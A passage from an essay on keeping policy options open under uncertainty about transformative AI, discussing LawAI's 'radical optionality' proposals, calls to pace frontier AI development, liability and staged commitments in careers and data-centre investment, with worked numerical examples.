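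The health service could also pay to improve its chances. Each increase of 10 percentage points in q is worth 4 in this example, so it would be worth paying up to 8 for a larger trial that would raise q from 60% to 80%.

### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want governments to prepare for AI regulation without yet imposing much of it. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, may well arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them. A technology this important, with both military and civilian uses, will need some government oversight. Building institutions that can provide it takes years.

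The first assumption is easy to accept, because even the LEAP experts' late dates for AGI imply roughly a 20% chance of it by 2039. The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire and train a competent regulator in a month, it would lose little by waiting until it needed one.

The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock think governments should spend on keeping their options open: "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose better preparation costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and would reduce the damage by $1 trillion if transformative AI came in that time. The $10 billion would be well spent if the chance of needing it exceeded 1%. The argument works less well for political capital, because a minister who uses up a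 year's goodwill on a reporting law may have none left for the stricter law that the reports turn out to justify.

#### The measures

Most of the measures gather information or build skills, and each keeps a particular choice open.

| Measure | What a government could still do later |
|---|---|
| Companies publish safety information, report sensitive details to an agency and submit to audits | Write rules that fit what AI systems can really do |
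| The law protects employees who report dangers | Respond to a risk that a company has kept quiet |
| Agencies can update definitions, and some rules start only at a set trigger | Regulate the right systems without passing a new law |
| Governments and independent organisations test AI systems | Check a company's claims before relying on them |
| Companies protect their models and research secrets better | Limit who can use a dangerous model |
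| Governments hire more technical experts | Carry out any of the above quickly |

The theft of a model is the clearest case of irreversibility. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model anywhere. A government can postpone the release of a dangerous model, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

Legal definitions also become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the low estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, then after two years a company can train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation, which can fall below the law's threshold. An agency with the power to update the threshold could correct this much faster than a parliament.

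Bullock (2026) adds that the United States should not block state AI laws too early or too broadly. If Congress blocked them before agreeing on its own, it would remove the only rules available without replacing them. Bullock also points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, though most leading AI companies are American.

#### Against the market alone and against strict precaution

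Winter and Bullock reject two simpler policies. Under "permissionless innovation", governments would enforce existing laws and otherwise leave AI to voluntary standards. Under strict precaution, they would restrict advanced AI until its developers prove it safe. Bullock objects that both policies commit society to one view of a technology that nobody understands well. If AI turns out to be dangerous, a government that left everything to the market will have to build its institutions during a crisis. A government that restricted AI will have given up medicines and other benefits for nothing if the technology turns out to be mostly harmless.

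As a case against strict precaution, this argument depends on q. If there is a good chance that the dangers will become clear in time, a government does better to prepare and wait. If the first clear evidence is likely to be a catastrophe, waiting is riskier. Bullock accepts that someone who is confident that strict rules would do more good than harm should find radical optionality too weak, but he thinks they should still prefer it to current policy. That is probably right, unless passing a weak law makes legislators feel they have dealt with the problem and so delays a stronger one.

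He also sees no conflict with several milder proposals. In one, the government licenses private regulators that compete for AI companies' business. In another, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and the companies have to insure themselves against it.

#### Convenience, misuse and the missing trigger

Radical optionality may simply suit AI companies. They would have to share information now, while costly restrictions would come later or never. A company that makes money while the government waits will favour waiting whatever the value of q. Clark works at Anthropic, agrees with all the recommendations and has argued for many of them for years. Bullock says openly that he expects companies to benefit in the long run, because they will be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands regulation.

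Industry support doesn't make the measures bad, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to ask for audits and protected whistleblowers. Also accepting rules that start automatically at a stated level of danger would be a harder test for companies, because those rules would cost them money when their models were most valuable.

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures give officials little power to abuse. They take seriously the danger of governments seizing control of AI, so they advise against a large expansion of emergency powers, and they suggest that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. Clark is less reassured, because he thinks a determined government can usually turn a mild power into a far more forceful one than its authors intended.

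The people who create a power also can't choose who will hold it. One reader of Bullock's article pointed to the US Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 on the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the country's technology regulation. According to this reader, the president can now fire the commissioners at will, which makes it hard to build up an independent expert staff. This objection is stronger for some measures than for others. A president could misuse a power to demand companies' secrets, but it is hard to see how a president would misuse a law that protects whistleblowers.

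Winter and Bullock also have no general rule for when a government should stop preparing and act. Bullock concedes that people will disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation imperative. Such disagreement can reduce the value of waiting. At the current pace, waiting was worth 24 to the health service, assuming it always acts once it has the results. If disagreement stops it from acting in time in six cases out of ten, waiting is worth only 9.6, slightly less than setting the standard at once.

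Rules with a trigger, one of the recommended measures, could fill part of the gap. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought suggest agreeing in advance on what will count as the start of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Their example is the point when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. As with the similar trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed, someone would first have to decide how to measure the share of labour automated.

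### Chances that disappear early

Waiting would be easier to defend if a better decision-maker were coming. Some people who expect superintelligence think humanity should focus on making it share human aims, then let it solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, investing heavily in human-led searches now will mainly help patients who need a drug before then. For other problems, the chance to act will disappear before an AI that could solve them exists.

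Sometimes a problem arrives before the better AI that might help solve it. For example, a small group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country or an AI company. Better AI couldn't then restore the balance of power, because the group would control that too.

In other cases, governments set the rules for a problem before it arrives. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may influence how many drones they build later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Diplomats who leave the rules for space to future experts may find that today's negotiators have already decided most of them. Early decisions also matter when processes are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians elected shortly before an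 intelligence explosion may still be in office when it ends.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. If the benefit to a country grows with the square root of its share, for example, the guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. But once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from the deal. More information therefore removes this option, the reverse of what happens in the training-centre example. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promises credible would be very hard.

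A government that decides to wait is making a choice that has consequences, but it can postpone some decisions. For example, countries could agree for now not to send probes to settle other solar systems. They would give up very little by waiting, and could decide once they understood the question better.

### Buying time

People can try to extend an option that is about to expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to keep humanity's options open. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees were asking for an option in the economists' sense, because a government that had such tools could still decide not to use them.

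In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a general pacing of AI development, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of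 only 14 days. The company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

The health service's standard gives an idea of how much such a wait could be worth. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to develop and progress stops during the wait.

| Wait per generation | Doubling time | Chance that trial results come in time | Value of waiting for them |
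|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 months | 60% | 24 |
| 14 days | 3.9 months | 65% | 26 |
| 60 days | 4.8 months | 80% | 32 |
| 90 days | 5.4 months | 90% | 36 |

The true gains would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. The speed limit might have a larger effect if progress accelerates. A compulsory 90-day wait between generations would limit a company to at most four generations a year, however fast its AI worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. A company might evade the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of which makes a model "much stronger", so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how the law defines that phrase.

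Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose large benefits, and he believes careful companies can make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last belief more than he argues for it. The disagreement affects how long the wait should be. Waiting 90 days per generation may help a lot if safety researchers know what to do and only need time, but it may change little if nobody knows how to control much stronger models.

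David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He meant that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf, who does want regulation, had already pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

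The criticism fits audits and embedded evaluators better than it fits the speed limit. Audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. The speed limit is a poor way to protect a leader, because the company with the strongest model has the most to lose from leaving it idle while competitors catch up. A law could still favour large companies through exemptions or the choice of evaluators.

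In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, instead of official approval. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without anyone having to predict which harms will occur. But companies pay only after the harm is done, and they can't pay more than they are worth. If a model could cause $5 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion, liability gives the developer a reason to worry about only a fifth of the damage.

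A company or country that slows down voluntarily may just fall behind if others don't do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that most rules of this kind would need international agreement, because otherwise they would favour whoever ignored them. They mention two other ways to gain time. A country with a large lead could use part of it to go slowly through the most dangerous period. Developers could also speed up work on algorithms now, which would leave fewer improvements to find once AI did the research and so make the fastest period less extreme. However, the intelligence explosion would then start sooner, and governments would have less time to prepare.

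### Careers and investment in stages

Most people can't slow AI down, but many can divide a commitment into parts. Suppose a student is considering a five-year training course that costs her 20 a year in fees and lost earnings. The qualification will be worth 250 if people still do the job, and nothing if AI takes it over. At even odds, the whole course is worth 125 − 100 = 25. Now suppose that she will know the answer after two years and can leave. She then completes a course with a net value of 150 half of the time and loses 40 the other half, so it is worth

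0.5 · 150 − 0.5 · 40 = 55.

The course is worth more than twice as much because she can leave. If she learns the answer only after four years, the course is worth 35. This favours courses that begin with general subjects and award a useful certificate on the way, since the first two years would then have value even if she left.

Flexibility has drawbacks here too. If the flexible course is less specialised, its final qualification may be worth less. If the qualification were worth 190 instead of 250, the flexible course would be worth no more to her than the rigid one. Also, a person who changes direction every year to keep all options open never gets good enough at anything to benefit from them.

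Some career options expire. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies today by refusing to work for those that behave badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they do this as a group, and soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI does their research. Researchers who want to use it therefore can't wait to see how AI develops.

Companies can go in stages as well, and they often do best to start with whatever is slow and cheap. Suppose a company might need a new data centre. The connection to the electricity grid takes four years and costs 5, and the building takes one year and costs 100. The finished centre will be worth 150 if demand is strong, which has a 30% chance, and 40 if it is weak. If the company pays for everything now, it loses 32 on average. If it orders the connection now and puts up the building only if demand proves strong, it gains

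0.3 · (150 − 100) − 5 = 10.

If it does nothing until demand is clear, it will have to wait four years for electricity.

Staging works less well when suppliers sell out. AI developers have signed enormous contracts for computing power years in advance, partly because competitors may buy all the chips while a company waits for certainty. Before signing, a company can still negotiate a right to cancel or to resell what it doesn't need. In the data centre example, suppose a single contract covers the connection and the building, with a right to cancel the building once demand is clear. Cancelling would cost 15, so the contract is worth 0.3 · 50 − 0.7 · 15 − 5, or −0.5. The company should sign only if it can get the cancellation fee below about 14.
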